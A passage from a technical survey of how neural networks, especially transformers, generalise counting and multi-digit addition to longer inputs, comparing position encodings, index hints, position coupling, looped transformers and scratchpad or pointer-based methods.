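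A model that has never seen the token for 51 cannot be expected to write it, which is also why the count-list network failed. Adding the sequence from 1 to 100 to the training data did not help. The transformers learned to recite it perfectly but still scored 0% when counting more than 50 items. Chang and Bisk had more success with a shifted start, in which a row might begin with 45 and the model counted on from there. Training then included every number up to 100, but no row had more than 50 items. The table shows how often four-layer models gave the right count at positions 51 to 100.

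| Model | Best of five runs | Median run |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 100% | 100% |
| LSTM | 100% | 100% |
| S4 (newer recurrent design) | 100% | 100% |
| Mamba (newer recurrent design) | 97.5% | 51.7% |
| RWKV-v6 (newer recurrent design) | 93.8% | 84.0% |
| Transformer with RoPE | 98.9% | 96.6% |
| Transformer with sinusoidal encoding | 48.6% | 36.7% |
| Transformer without position encoding | 46.1% | 39.2% |

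The two older recurrent networks needed only one layer for this. After training on 50-item rows, the RoPE transformer scored 98.9% on rows of 100 but only 22.1% on rows of 200. In *Reproducing Recurrent Transformers*, Berni, Vullo and Kavuncu (2026) retried the shifted start with training rows of up to 25 items and test rows of 200. Their transformers scored at most about 27%, and running the same layers repeatedly made no real difference.

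Recurrent networks have an advantage because they apply the same update to their internal state for every item, so counting from 50 to 51 repeats a step they have already used many times. A transformer processes all the items in parallel. To keep a running count in the same way, it would need to pass the total from each token to the next, and *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (2026) points out that each pass requires another layer. Transformers can count by other methods, but those may not extend to longer inputs. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast when they trained models on modular addition of number sequences. Recurrent networks reused what they had learned at one length for other lengths, while transformers largely learned each length separately.

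Chang and Bisk also tested counting modulo 10, where the count returns to 0 after 9, as the units digit does. They note that a stack of such counters could represent any whole number if each one advanced when the one below it wrapped around, but they did not test such a stack, so the models never had to carry. The older recurrent networks scored 100% again. Among the transformers, sinusoidal encoding now scored 100%, while RoPE, which had been the best encoding for counting with whole-number tokens, scored 11.8%, about what guessing would give.

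### Learning to count from the sequence itself

The models described so far learned the task from training examples, but Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, tested a model that had never seen a numeral in training. They trained a 300-million-parameter network on 150 billion symbols of artificial data. Each training sequence came from a different, randomly generated program, so the network could predict a sequence only by working out its pattern from its earlier symbols. The network combines attention with layers that keep a running state, as recurrent networks do.

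They then gave it the numbers from 2 to 99,999 in order, separated by commas, and had it predict each number from all the earlier ones. Its parameters stayed fixed, so anything it learned about counting came from the earlier numbers in the sequence. Its predictions became exact at three digits for increments with no carry, at four digits for those with one carry, and at five digits for those that carried across two or more nines.

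The model took longer to learn harder carries, but these are also rarer in the sequence. Before reaching three-digit numbers, it had been trained on 88 increments without a carry. Before four-digit numbers, it had been trained on 90 with exactly one carry, and before five-digit numbers, on 99 that carry past two or more nines. The model therefore became exact on each kind after roughly the same number of examples. This comparison is rough because the results are grouped by digit count, but rarity could explain much of the apparent difficulty of long carries. The result is also weaker evidence of a general rule than success at an unseen length would be, because the model kept receiving correct examples at each new length.

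### What a second number adds

The successor task tests carrying without requiring a model to line up two numbers. Each digit of the answer depends on one digit of the input and on whether a carry has arrived. The carry always starts at the right-hand end, and once it stops it cannot start again. In ordinary addition, a carry can start in any column, and the model has to find two input digits for each digit of the answer, often at different distances from it.

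With sinusoidal encoding and the hand-drawn window, Duan and colleagues' model scored 100% on 60-digit successors but 0% on ten-digit sums, even though the researchers had placed the matching digits side by side. Success on the successor task is therefore poor evidence that a design will learn to add long numbers. The task is more useful for diagnosing failures, because a model that cannot copy and carry along one number is unlikely to manage with two.

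## Two-number addition: digit order, padding and position

To add two long numbers, a model needs the rule for adding a column of digits with a carry, and a way to find the two digits that belong in each column. Short sums contain every case of the rule, but matching digits are farther apart in longer sums. Most of the gains in two-number addition since 2023 have come from making those digits easier to find.

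### Unseen labels and unseen distances

Writing both operands and the sum units first turns 12 + 34 = 46 into 21+43=64. If both operands have *n* digits, the next two digits to add are always *n* and 2*n* + 1 places behind the latest token. These distances are 3 and 7 in a three-digit sum, and 100 and 201 in a 100-digit sum. They are constant within a sum, so a model trained only on three-digit sums can fit its training data without learning that they grow with *n*.

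A longer sum also contains position labels that the model never saw in training. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) isolated this problem with a simpler task, copying the token a fixed number of places before the end of a string. They trained one-layer models on strings of 8 to 16 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 48. With a learned vector for each position, accuracy fell from 100% to about 7%, barely above the 5% expected from guessing. They proved that the training strings have no effect on the vectors for positions beyond the longest training string, so those vectors stay at their random starting values or shrink towards zero. Neither stretching the trained vectors over the longer string nor reusing the last one helped.

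RoPE did much better, still scoring 83% at 48 tokens when the model had to copy the token one place back. Attention scores under RoPE depend on the distance between two tokens, not their absolute positions, so "one place back" works at any length. The remaining drop in accuracy occurs because attention weights add up to 1, so every extra token takes a little weight away from the right one. For this tiny model, the fitted formula gives the right token a weight of about 0.87 at 16 tokens and 0.54 at 48.

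In a sum, however, the right distance changes with the length. *Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) tested new distances separately from new positions. Its models copied ten tokens after a delay, always within a window of 256 tokens, so no test contained an unfamiliar position. The training delays were between 15 and 25 tokens. The models did well on those delays and worse on others, and RoPE was the worst of the three designs compared. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) likewise describes RoPE as acting like a look-back of fixed length. So RoPE can carry a familiar distance over to longer strings, but it gives little help with the new distances that longer sums need.

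### Writing the units digit first

To write the answer to 2748 + 5253 = 8001 in reading order, a model must start with the 8, but the thousands digits give only 2 + 5 = 7. The missing 1 depends on a carry from the units column, where 8 + 3 = 11. The tens and hundreds columns each sum to 9, so they produce a carry only if they receive one. The model therefore has to check every lower column in one pass through its layers before it writes anything, and then repeat most of that work for the next digit.

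*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* breaks the search into two checks, whether a column produces a carry and whether it adds up to nine. In its experiments, models learned the higher digits more slowly, which the paper attributes to carries from the lower digits.

Zhao and colleagues found nearly the opposite on different sums, also with the top digit first. Their models learned the higher digits before the lower ones and seemed to rely on the higher digits to learn the lower ones. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit of the training answers with a random one, the models never learned the lower digits. Randomising the hundreds digit delayed learning of the units digit from about 40,000 training steps to 200,000, while randomising the units digit did not hinder learning of the higher digits. In the schoolbook method, the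 higher digits depend on the lower ones, so these models were probably learning something else.

With reversed output, the model doesn't need to look ahead. The answer to the same sum is written 1008. The model writes the 1 from 8 + 3 = 11, then the 0 from 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, and continues one column at a time. It doesn't have to store the carry, because the carry can be computed from the digits already written using Kim and No's rule.

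Zhou and colleagues found that models extended better to longer numbers when the digits were reversed than when they were in reading order, with all four treatments of position that they compared. In reading order, even their best encoding lost accuracy beyond 60 digits. Models also improved gradually in reading order, whereas with reversed numbers they made little progress at first and then improved abruptly. Reversal does not help the model find the digits of a column. Duan and colleagues' models also wrote the units digit first, but those with ordinary position encodings still failed at ten digits.

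### Padding the operands

If the operands differ in length, the distances between matching digits depend on both lengths. Zero-padding adds leading zeros to the shorter operand, and to the answer if needed, so that the operands are equally long and the answer always has one more digit. For example, 653 + 49 = 702 becomes 653+049=0702, or 653+049=2070 with the answer reversed. The model then doesn't have to work out where each number ends, which can be difficult. Zhou and colleagues found that models with most of the position encodings they tested tended to fail to identify where the addition started or ended, and stopped writing too early.

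Padding of this kind makes each sum regular, but matching digits are still farther apart in a 20-digit sum than in a five-digit one. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (Jelassi, Wu and colleagues, 2023) removed this difference by padding every number with blank tokens to the length of the test numbers. For a test on three-digit numbers, the training sum 12 + 39 became "1 2 blank + 3 9 blank". The 1 and the 3 are four places apart, as are the first 9 and the 3 in the test sum 999 + 345. Longer test numbers filled places that had held blanks during training, so the model never had to match digits at a new distance.

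### From 5 digits to 15 with relative positions

Jelassi and colleagues used encoder-only transformers, which read the whole problem and produce all the answer's digits at once, so the order of writing digits did not matter. They trained the models on numbers of up to five digits and compared absolute position encodings with relative ones, which represent how far apart two tokens are and are used when one token attends to another. The table gives average accuracy over three runs. In the models with shared layers, every layer uses the same parameters.

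| Model | 6 digits | 10 digits | 15 digits | 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model with absolute positions | 3.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 layers, relative positions | 100% | 99.9% | 97.2% | 21.3% |
| 10 wider layers, relative positions | 98.9% | 74.6% | 47.3% | 0.4% |
| 6 shared layers, relative positions | 92.1% | 70.6% | 31.2% | 0.1% |
| 10 wider shared layers, relative positions | 100% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 18.2% |

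All of the models added five-digit numbers perfectly. Jelassi and colleagues say absolute positions fail because the model adds a position's vector to each digit, and so has to learn the rules of addition separately for every position. A model trained on five-digit numbers therefore hasn't learned to add in the sixth place.

The best relative models reached three times the training length, which was a large advance at the time. But this was partly due to the padding, which required knowing the test length before training. The result also depended on the model's design. Increasing model size hurt performance with ordinary layers but improved it with shared ones, and a variant of relative encoding that also modified the queries did worse in most of the comparisons. The paper lists generalisation to 20 digits among its contributions, but no model got more than 21.3% of the 20-digit sums right.

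Other relative encodings add a number to each attention score but calculate it in different ways. T5 learns one number for each distance up to a limit and a single shared number for all greater distances. The choice of encoding can matter even on trivial tasks. In the copying experiments of Singh and colleagues, copying the previous token with ALiBi succeeded 97% of the time, but copying the token two places back succeeded only 11% to 13% of the time, because ALiBi's distance penalty always favours the nearest token.

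FIRE, the encoding that worked best for Zhou and colleagues, lets a small neural network *f* choose the number. If a token at position *i* attends to an earlier one at position *j*, the number it adds is

*b*(*i*, *j*) = *f*(ψ(*i* − *j*) / ψ(max(*L*, *i*))), where ψ(*x*) = log(*cx* + 1)

and training sets *c* and *L*. The distance *i* − *j* can never exceed *i*, so the fraction stays between 0 and 1 however long the string becomes. The network may meet new combinations of distance and position in a longer sum, but it never meets an input outside its familiar range.

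### Randomising the position labels

Randomised position encoding, which Ruoss and colleagues proposed in 2023, is a different way to avoid unfamiliar labels. During training, the program draws labels at random from a range longer than any planned test and assigns them to the tokens in increasing order. The eight tokens of "478+356=" might receive the labels 4, 19, 23, 60, 61, 88, 130 and 152 instead of 1 to 8. Even short sums then train the model on high labels and large gaps between them.

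How well the method works depends on the encoding that uses the labels. Zhou and colleagues found that it greatly improved FIRE but made Kerple, another relative encoding, much worse. In their position coupling paper, Cho and colleagues tried a simpler version, in which the labels stay consecutive and only their starting point is random. Their models still did not extend to longer sums. Since every label had appeared in training, unfamiliar labels cannot fully explain the failure.

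In *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) replaced the whole-number position labels with random decimal values, which work with sinusoidal encoding, RoPE or ALiBi. They report better results on length generalisation tasks and on tests of everyday reasoning. The method still doesn't indicate which digits belong together.

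### Index hints and the problem of seeds

Index hints do give that information, by putting a marker before each digit. With the digits in their usual order, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2+a3b9=a8b1. To write the digit after the b in the answer, the model finds the earlier b's and adds the digits that follow them. It can do this by matching symbols, however far apart they are. Transformers learn this kind of matching readily. Hattie Zhou and colleagues, who introduced index hints in 2023, attribute the hints' effect to the simpler program they make possible.

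Nogueira and colleagues had already marked each digit with its power of ten, but a 20-digit number then contained markers that never appeared in 15-digit training sums. Index hints avoid this by starting at a random point in the list of markers. The same column might have the marker b in one training sum and z in the next, so even short sums can train the model on every marker. The length of the list still limits how long the numbers can be. Zhou and colleagues used 102 markers, just enough for 100-digit operands and the extra digit their sum may need.

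Zhou and colleagues extended addition from 40 digits to 100 by combining index hints with reversed numbers, FIRE and randomised positions. They used a transformer with 25 million parameters and 30 million training sums. Without the hints, none of the four ways of handling position extended to longer sums, and two did badly even on 40-digit sums, which were in the training range. When models trained on ten digits without hints attempted 11-digit sums, they often used a digit next to the one they should have added. Zhou and colleagues then put the digits of each column side by side, but the model started to write its answers in neighbouring positions instead.

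The ten runs differed widely on longer sums. Zhou and colleagues also tried three sets of starting weights, each with five orders of the training data. Changing only the order could make a large difference, although some starting weights did well with almost any order. Accuracy on long sums also rose and fell during training while accuracy on short sums stayed perfect, so short sums alone could not be used to choose a model or decide when to stop training.

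Neither larger models nor the usual methods against overfitting solved this. A model with 5 million parameters reached 80% accuracy at 100 digits and did better than one with 268 million. Strong dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, made results much worse. Weight decay, which keeps the parameters small, helped only slightly.

Excluding two runs that scored close to zero, over 90% of the wrong answers to 100-digit sums had a single wrong digit. Most runs had therefore learned to find nearly all the columns, and their remaining errors looked more like occasional slips than the result of a mistaken method.

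### Giving the digits of a column the same label

Index hints roughly double the length of the problem, and the model has to write the hints in its answer as well. Position coupling puts the same information into the position labels. Cho and colleagues give this example for 653 + 49 = 702, with zero-padding and a reversed answer:

| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
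| Ordinary label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Coupled label | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The three units digits (3, 9 and 2) share the label 8, the tens digits share 7 and the hundreds digits share 6. When the model reaches the equals sign, labelled 9, it needs the digits labelled 8. After writing the units digit, labelled 8, it needs the digits labelled 7. At every step and for every length, the digits it needs have a label one lower than the latest token's, so the two changing distances no longer matter.

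The 6 at the start of the row is arbitrary. In training, the program picks a random starting label for each sum so that every label is trained. In testing, it uses a fixed starting label. The model learns one vector per label, as in the earliest absolute encodings.

McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, independently developed almost the same method and named it Abacus embeddings. They reverse the operands as well as the answer and do not pad them. Signs get the label 0, and the labels rise from the units digit:

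| Token | 3 | 5 | 6 | + | 9 | 4 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abacus label | 6 | 7 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

To test whether alignment was the difficulty, McLeish and colleagues also used a task without carrying. The model received two bit strings containing only one 1 in total, and had to write a string as long as the longer one with the 1 in the same place. Models with Abacus labels generalized to longer strings much better than those with FIRE or no position encoding, which supports their view that lining up digits is harder for a transformer than adding them.

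### How far shared labels reach

Cho and colleagues trained single-layer transformers, with eight runs for each training length. They counted a length as reached if the median run got more than 95% of sums right. Models trained on up to 10 digits reached 70 digits, those trained on up to 20 reached 135, and those trained on up to 30 reached 200, the longest length the labels allowed in this experiment.

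They also tested index hints under the same conditions, using their own implementation because the original code was not available. After training on up to 30 digits, those models did not generalize beyond 50 digits and failed completely at 70. This agrees well with the results of Zhou and colleagues, whose best run with the same training length reached 45 digits.

McLeish and colleagues trained models on every combination of operand lengths up to 20 digits, for 24 hours on one GPU. With Abacus labels and an ordinary stack of layers, the models averaged 92.9% accuracy on sums longer than those in training, up to 100 digits. Reusing layers raised this to 99.1%. Five models that applied the same eight layers twice each got at least 95% of 120-digit sums right. The table compares the main results.

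| | Jelassi and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Cho and colleagues | McLeish and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest training operands | 5 digits | 40 digits | 30 digits | 20 digits |
| Test operands | 15 digits | 100 digits | 200 digits | 120 digits |
| Accuracy | 98.3% | Above 98% | Above 95% | At least 95% |
| Runs behind the figure | Mean of 3 | Best of 10 | Median of 8 | Each of 5 |
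| Help with columns | Blanks keep the distances fixed | Same marker for each column | Same label for each column | Same label for each column |

The sixfold extension that McLeish and colleagues report depends partly on the range of starting labels they chose. They drew the starting label from 1 to 101, and 20-digit training sums have answers of up to 21 digits, so the highest label in training was 121. A 120-digit sum, with its possible extra digit, needs exactly 121 labels. When they widened the range and trained on longer sums, the models reached up to 6.8 times the training length but had trouble with the highest labels, which occur only when a long number starts near the top of the range.

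When Cho and colleagues extended the range to 500 digits, models trained on up to 160 digits did well, but models trained on up to 40 or 80 did not. The labels do not explain this limit. If a model had learned an exact rule for moving from label to label, training on 40 digits should have been enough. The models may have had too little practice with the highest labels, and their attention may also have spread over too many tokens, as it did in Singh and colleagues' copying task.

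Cho and colleagues also saved several versions of each model during training and kept the one with the lowest error on 200-digit sums. The models were not trained on those sums, but this selection may have raised their scores, because Zhou and colleagues had found that accuracy on long sums can fluctuate during training. All of these studies tested on random sums, so high scores are weak evidence that the models can handle long carry chains.

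The best data format depended on the size of the model. With coupled labels, one-layer models were nearly perfect when the data used both padded numbers and reversed answers, and padding alone helped somewhat. Six-layer models did better than one-layer models when the data used neither, but slightly worse when it used both. Cho and colleagues suspect that a larger network more easily learns a shortcut that works only at the training lengths.

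### Which results depend on knowing the columns

Index hints, position coupling and Abacus all depend on experimenters who already know how addition works and write a program to identify the columns and label the digits, in both training and test sums. Cho and colleagues describe their method as a way to put the known structure of a task into a transformer. The models still have to learn how to add two digits, when to carry and how to use the labels. The 200-digit result is therefore good evidence that a transformer can learn a column procedure from examples and repeat it many more times than it did in training, but it is no evidence that a transformer can discover the columns.

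The other methods provide less information about how to add. Reversed output fixes the order in which the model produces the digits, and zero-padding shows where the numbers begin and end. Relative and randomised positions contain no information about addition. Jelassi and colleagues' models came closest to learning which digits line up without being shown, but only with a fixed spacing that ordinary text would not have. Duan and colleagues' attention bias calibration takes the alignment from a trained model but assumes that it follows straight lines in the attention matrix.

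The need for labels also limits where these methods apply. Cho and colleagues chose tasks where it is obvious which tokens match, and left open how to find such matches in ordinary language. They later extended the labels to sums with many operands. McLeish and colleagues found that Abacus labels also improve addition when combined with FIRE or RoPE. A general language model would need FIRE or RoPE for the rest of its text, but they did not train such a model on language.

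### What has changed since 2024

Several later designs try to have the model work out the labels itself. In *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to predict each next token along with its coupled label. The experimenter must still supply correct labels for training, but at test time the model produces the labels for its own output. This allows position coupling on tasks where the right labels depend on the input and a fixed formula cannot assign them. They also argue on theoretical grounds that coupling helps because each new token depends on only a few earlier ones, and shared labels bring those few close together.

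PRISM, the design in *Position as Probability* (Lee, 2025), uses no column labels. The model represents each token's position as a set of probabilities and learns when to move the position forward, move it back or reset it. After training on ten-digit sums with written-out steps, it handled sums of more than 30 digits. Coupled models reached 70 digits from the same training length, but they were given labels showing which digits to match. The written-out steps also make the comparison inexact.

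Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Addressing in Language Models via Contexualized Equivariant Positional Encoding*, propose a positional encoding that every layer updates based on the tokens' content. On addition problems like those of McLeish and colleagues, it averaged about 33% accuracy, which is clearly better than the 27% of FIRE, another general-purpose encoding, but far below what Abacus labels achieve.

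Researchers still disagree about whether a transformer needs position encoding at all. In a decoder, each token attends only to earlier ones, which gives the model some information about order even without position encoding. In Nevermann and Gros's copying tasks, models without any position encoding handled new distances better than those with ALiBi or RoPE. But on addition, both Zhou and colleagues and Cho and colleagues found that such models did much worse than those with the best encodings. These results need not conflict, because copying after a delay requires finding one block of tokens, whereas addition requires matching two numbers digit by digit. The best encoding for one task may therefore be a poor choice for another.

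*Extrapolation by Association*, a 2025 paper, found that models could also extend the main task further if they practised a related task at greater lengths. For generalization to new distances, Nevermann and Gros found that a second copying task mostly harmed models with RoPE, while models with ALiBi or no position encoding improved at distances moderately outside the training range but got worse at larger ones.

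Some older results no longer describe what transformers can do. Jelassi and colleagues' 15 digits and Zhou and colleagues' 2.5-fold extension were records when they appeared, but models whose position labels are shared by the digits in each column surpassed both in 2024. Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that reliable length generalisation remained out of reach no longer holds for models with these column labels, since the median or average run now succeeds. Luck still affects reported results, though. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, for example, reports the best of five seeds for each design. Position coupling and Abacus also contradict the view that absolute positions cannot extend to longer sums. Both use learned absolute labels, which work because the digits in a column share them and training covers the whole range of labels.

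In June 2026, *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* described ordinary transformers as still struggling to extend even binary addition to longer numbers unless they receive explicit index hints.

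## Two-number addition: loops, written-out steps and self-made training data

Column labels help a transformer find the digits it has to add, but they do not change how much computation it does. The schoolbook method takes one step per column, so adding two 100-digit numbers takes 100 steps, while a transformer has the same number of layers however long the numbers are. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), in which Hattie Zhou and colleagues introduced index hints, points out that a network of constant depth cannot directly simulate a loop with an arbitrary number of iterations.

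Writing the answer in reverse reduces this mismatch, because the model then runs all its layers again for every column. The mismatch matters most when the model writes the leading digit first or produces all the digits at once. A fixed number of layers prevents the network from repeating the column rule internally until the digits run out, but it does not make long addition impossible, because networks can also compute carries in parallel.

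### Running the same layers more times

A looped transformer feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block, as many times as the problem needs. Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, began by writing a loop of this kind by hand for binary addition. Each pass adds the two bits in every column while ignoring carries. It also collects the carries, moves them one place to the left, and treats them as the second number in the next pass. For 1011 + 0110 = 10001 (11 + 6 = 17), the passes go like this:

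| Pass | Sum without carries | Carries, moved left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 01011 | 00110 |
| 1 | 01101 | 00100 |
| 2 | 01001 | 01000 |
| 3 | 00001 | 10000 |
| 4 | 10001 | 00000 |

The two numbers in every row add up to 17, and the procedure ends when no carries remain. For *n*-bit numbers, *n* + 1 passes are always enough. Every pass is the same short operation, which a few layers can perform on numbers of any length.

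The handwritten loop shows only that a suitable procedure exists. Training used neither that loop nor its intermediate rows. Fan and colleagues gave the model questions, answers and the number of passes to make, which they set to the number of bits. They ran a three-layer block four times for a four-bit sum and five times for a five-bit sum, and compared only the final output with the right answer. Because the same block has to give right answers after four passes and after five, training should favour a step that still works when it is repeated more often. Each pass also receives the original question again, which helps the model retain the input.

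To decide when to stop at test time, Fan and colleagues either supplied the number of passes or ran the loop up to a maximum and used the answer from the pass where the model was most confident. The confidence rule worked well for addition because the model, once it reached an answer, tended to keep it for several passes.

The models were trained on numbers of 1 to 19 bits, without position encoding, and produced the whole answer at once in normal reading order. Their accuracy, averaged over five runs, was still almost perfect about ten bits beyond the training range. An ordinary transformer with 20 times as many layers as the repeated block failed at that length. Matching the number of passes through the block to the length of the numbers helped more than making 20 passes for every sum. McLeish and colleagues also reused layers a fixed number of times.

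*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* repeated the experiment with 32 runs per method and found much lower average accuracy. The table covers nine test lengths from 20 to 60 bits. Its second column shows how often the answer was right at some point in the loop, a measure that requires knowing the correct answer. The third column shows accuracy when the model used its own stopping rule.

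| Passes in training | Right at the best pass | Right at the chosen pass | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 34.2% | 17.8% | 7.4 points |
| Number of bits | 22.1% | 14.3% | 9.9 points |
| Number of bits, plus or minus up to 5 at random | 30.9% | 29.6% | 5.9 points |
| Learned | 45.0% | 39.2% | 2.7 points |

With Fan and colleagues' schedule, in which the number of passes equals the number of bits, average accuracy across runs stayed above 90% only at 20 bits, one more than in training. The results from five runs may have been too favourable, or the two training set-ups may differ in some important detail. Some individual runs generalised to much longer inputs. Fixing either the starting weights or the order of the data did not remove the variation, which resembles what Zhou and colleagues found for ordinary transformers with index hints.

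The paper attributes the problem to the exact match between input length and number of passes. If a 12-bit sum always gets 12 passes, the block can learn a computation that is right at the twelfth pass but wrong at the eleventh and thirteenth. With a random number of passes, the same sum has to be right after 9 passes and after 15, so the block must learn to reach the answer and then keep it unchanged. This explains why the random schedule lost so little accuracy when the model had to choose its own stopping point.

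In the learned schedule, a small added component assigns a probability to each number of passes. During training, the program samples a number and rewards the component when the resulting error is low. At test time, the model uses the most probable number, up to 30. This version learns from questions and answers alone, without being told how many steps a sum should take, yet it did best on addition, with average accuracy above 90% up to 30 bits. On a copying task, its runs were again the most consistent, but its accuracy was the lowest of the four.

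### Writing the steps into the output

A model can also do more computation by writing more, since each new token requires another pass through all the layers. But in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) list several studies in which writing out the steps in a scratchpad did not significantly improve results on longer sums. They thought the format might be the problem, and looked for one in which each step is almost a copy of the previous one.

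Their model was the Turing machine, a theoretical computer that moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Since the tape changes in only one place at each step, a transformer can imitate the machine by copying the tape over and over with small edits. In this format, 478 + 56 becomes:

478+56 | 47i+5g (1,4) | 4h+f (1,34) | e+^ (0,534) | 534

The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the column being added, so i is a marked 8 and g is a marked 6. In the first step, 8 + 6 = 14, and the brackets hold the carry, 1, and the answer so far, 4. For the next step, the model copies both operands without the digits it has already added, and marks the 7 and the 5. It adds them to the carry to get 13, writes a 3 in front of the 4 and carries 1 again. The ^ shows that the second operand has no digits left.

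Hou and colleagues paired this format with a position encoding suited to copying. In each layer, six of the sixteen attention heads can attend only to the nearest one to six tokens, while the others can attend to the whole context but get no position information. This lets a model match the last few tokens it wrote to the same run of tokens in the previous step and copy the token that came next.

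After training on operands of up to 50 digits, the model got 98% of 100-digit sums right. The steps for one 100-digit sum add up to more than 15,000 symbols, so a 98% success rate allows only about one damaging mistake in 750,000 symbols. The model's context is limited to the latest 500 tokens, which is enough to include the previous step because each step takes about 200 symbols at most. At greater lengths, results still varied considerably between five starting points, though less than Zhou and colleagues had reported.

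Hou and colleagues proved that a transformer can implement their format for very long inputs, but the proof assumes that no run of a certain number of tokens occurs twice. If the trained model copies in the way the proof describes, a number such as 7777777777 could cause errors, because the model could not distinguish between identical runs of digits. The test used 288 random sums, which leave out both this kind of repetition and long carry chains, which often involve runs of nines.

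The training text gives the order of the columns, the digits in each, every carry and every partial answer, so the model doesn't have to discover any part of the procedure. It learns to follow the procedure reliably at twice the training length, which earlier scratchpad models had not managed. Hou and colleagues describe the written-out steps as long and cumbersome, and treat the result as evidence that length generalisation is possible rather than as a practical method.

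Patriota (2024), in *Arbitrary-Length Generalization for Addition in a Tiny Transformer*, went further and removed long inputs altogether. The two-layer network adds one column at a time. Its input is the previous column's result, a separator C and the next two digits, so 13C71 means that the last column made 13 and the next one is 7 + 1. The right output is 9. For 65785 + 8765, the calls to the network are:

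1. 55 gives 10.
2. 10C86 gives 15.
3. 15C77 gives 15.
4. 15C58 gives 14.
5. 14C6 gives 7.

Reading the last digit of each result from bottom to top gives 74550. The network correctly computed more than a thousand sums of up to 1,000 digits and a few of up to 300,000.

An ordinary script lines up the operands, selects the digits, passes each result to the next call and assembles the answer. Patriota defends this setup by pointing out that people also add in small segments and don't hold a long number in their heads. However, people decide for themselves which digits come next. The previous result is a number from 0 to 19 and there are 100 pairs of digits, so the network can receive only about 2,000 different inputs. Once it gets all of them right, sums of any length must also be right, so a 300,000-digit test reveals little more about the network than checking those 2,000 inputs would.

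### Letting the network choose where to read and write

Other researchers have left the digits outside the network but let the network decide where to look. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why some networks need this. It studies state space models, which are recurrent networks, such as Mamba, that compress everything they have read into a fixed-size state. Once such a model has read the question, everything it writes depends only on that state. If the state can take *N* values, the model can give at most *N* different answers, while the number of possible answers grows about tenfold with every digit. Writing out intermediate steps doesn't help, because those steps also come from the state.

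A state of 10,000 bits could distinguish all answers of about 3,000 digits, so the theorem does not explain why a model fails at 20 digits. It also does not apply to networks like Cottrell and Tsung's, which received the digits one column at a time.

Malach and colleagues gave their models access to the text through pointers. A model can create a pointer at the start of the question, move it one token left or right, and request the token under it. A program generated traces of schoolbook addition using these commands, and the models learned to reproduce the traces for operands of up to five digits. Mamba and an LSTM then added 1,000-digit numbers, the longest length tested, with perfect accuracy. An answer counted as correct only if the whole trace was also right. Without the pointers, or with only a single request for information, the models generalized little or not at all to longer numbers.

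Transformers trained on the same traces failed on longer sums. The recurrent networks probably did better because they process every column in the same way, from a fixed-size state and a new digit, whereas a transformer has to attend to a growing record. Restricting one transformer's attention to nearby tokens did not solve the problem.

As with Turing Programs, the traces contain the full procedure. The paper's second theorem proves that, for any task a computer can solve, there are traces that a very simple learner can extend to any length. This learner only looks up matching strings in its training data, so the traces must already contain nearly everything it needs.

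Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025), in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, make the same complaint about Hou and colleagues' format, which they say leaves the transformer to memorise an algorithm rather than work one out. Their own method is the forerunner of the grid controller that later added 5,000-digit numbers. The problem is written on an unbounded grid, and at every step the network reads one cell, writes a symbol there, and moves one cell in any of four directions or stays put. It learns from an expert program's demonstrations of addition, which include what the expert reads and writes and where it moves, but not what it stores in memory between moves.

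The network keeps a list of numbers, *h*, as its memory. When it reads the symbol *x*, it computes

*h*′ = *A*(*x*)*h*, *s* = *B*(*x*)*h*, *m* = *C*(*x*)*h*

where each symbol has its own trained matrices *A*, *B* and *C*. The vector *h*′ is the new memory, and the largest entries of *s* and *m* determine the symbol to write and the move to make. The decimal network has 8,900 parameters and trained on 225 sums. These were all 100 pairs of single digits, the 100 pairs of three-digit numbers made of one repeated digit, such as 444 + 777, and 25 random sums. For binary numbers, 20 sums were enough.

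Papazov and colleagues found no errors up to 2,450 decimal digits or 3,850 binary digits, where the computer's memory ran out. A 2,450-digit sum takes about 12 million moves, and one wrong move could spoil the answer, so the network's memory must be extremely stable. The test is less thorough on carries. At each length it consists of ten random sums and the 100 sums of repeated digits, which Papazov and colleagues consider the hard cases. But none of the repeated-digit sums sends a carry through a column that adds up to nine. For example, 444 + 555 has no carries, and in 777 + 777 every column produces its own. The ten random sums probably contained no carry that passed through five or more such columns in a row.

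The network had to work out what to remember, which is a real part of the problem that full traces would have solved for it. It still received every visible action, including the order in which the expert visits the columns. Papazov and colleagues also set the size of its memory to match the number of internal states in the expert program, which is 20 for decimal addition. They note that no general method can decide whether two agents of this kind always behave alike, so tests can raise confidence that the network matches the expert but cannot prove it.

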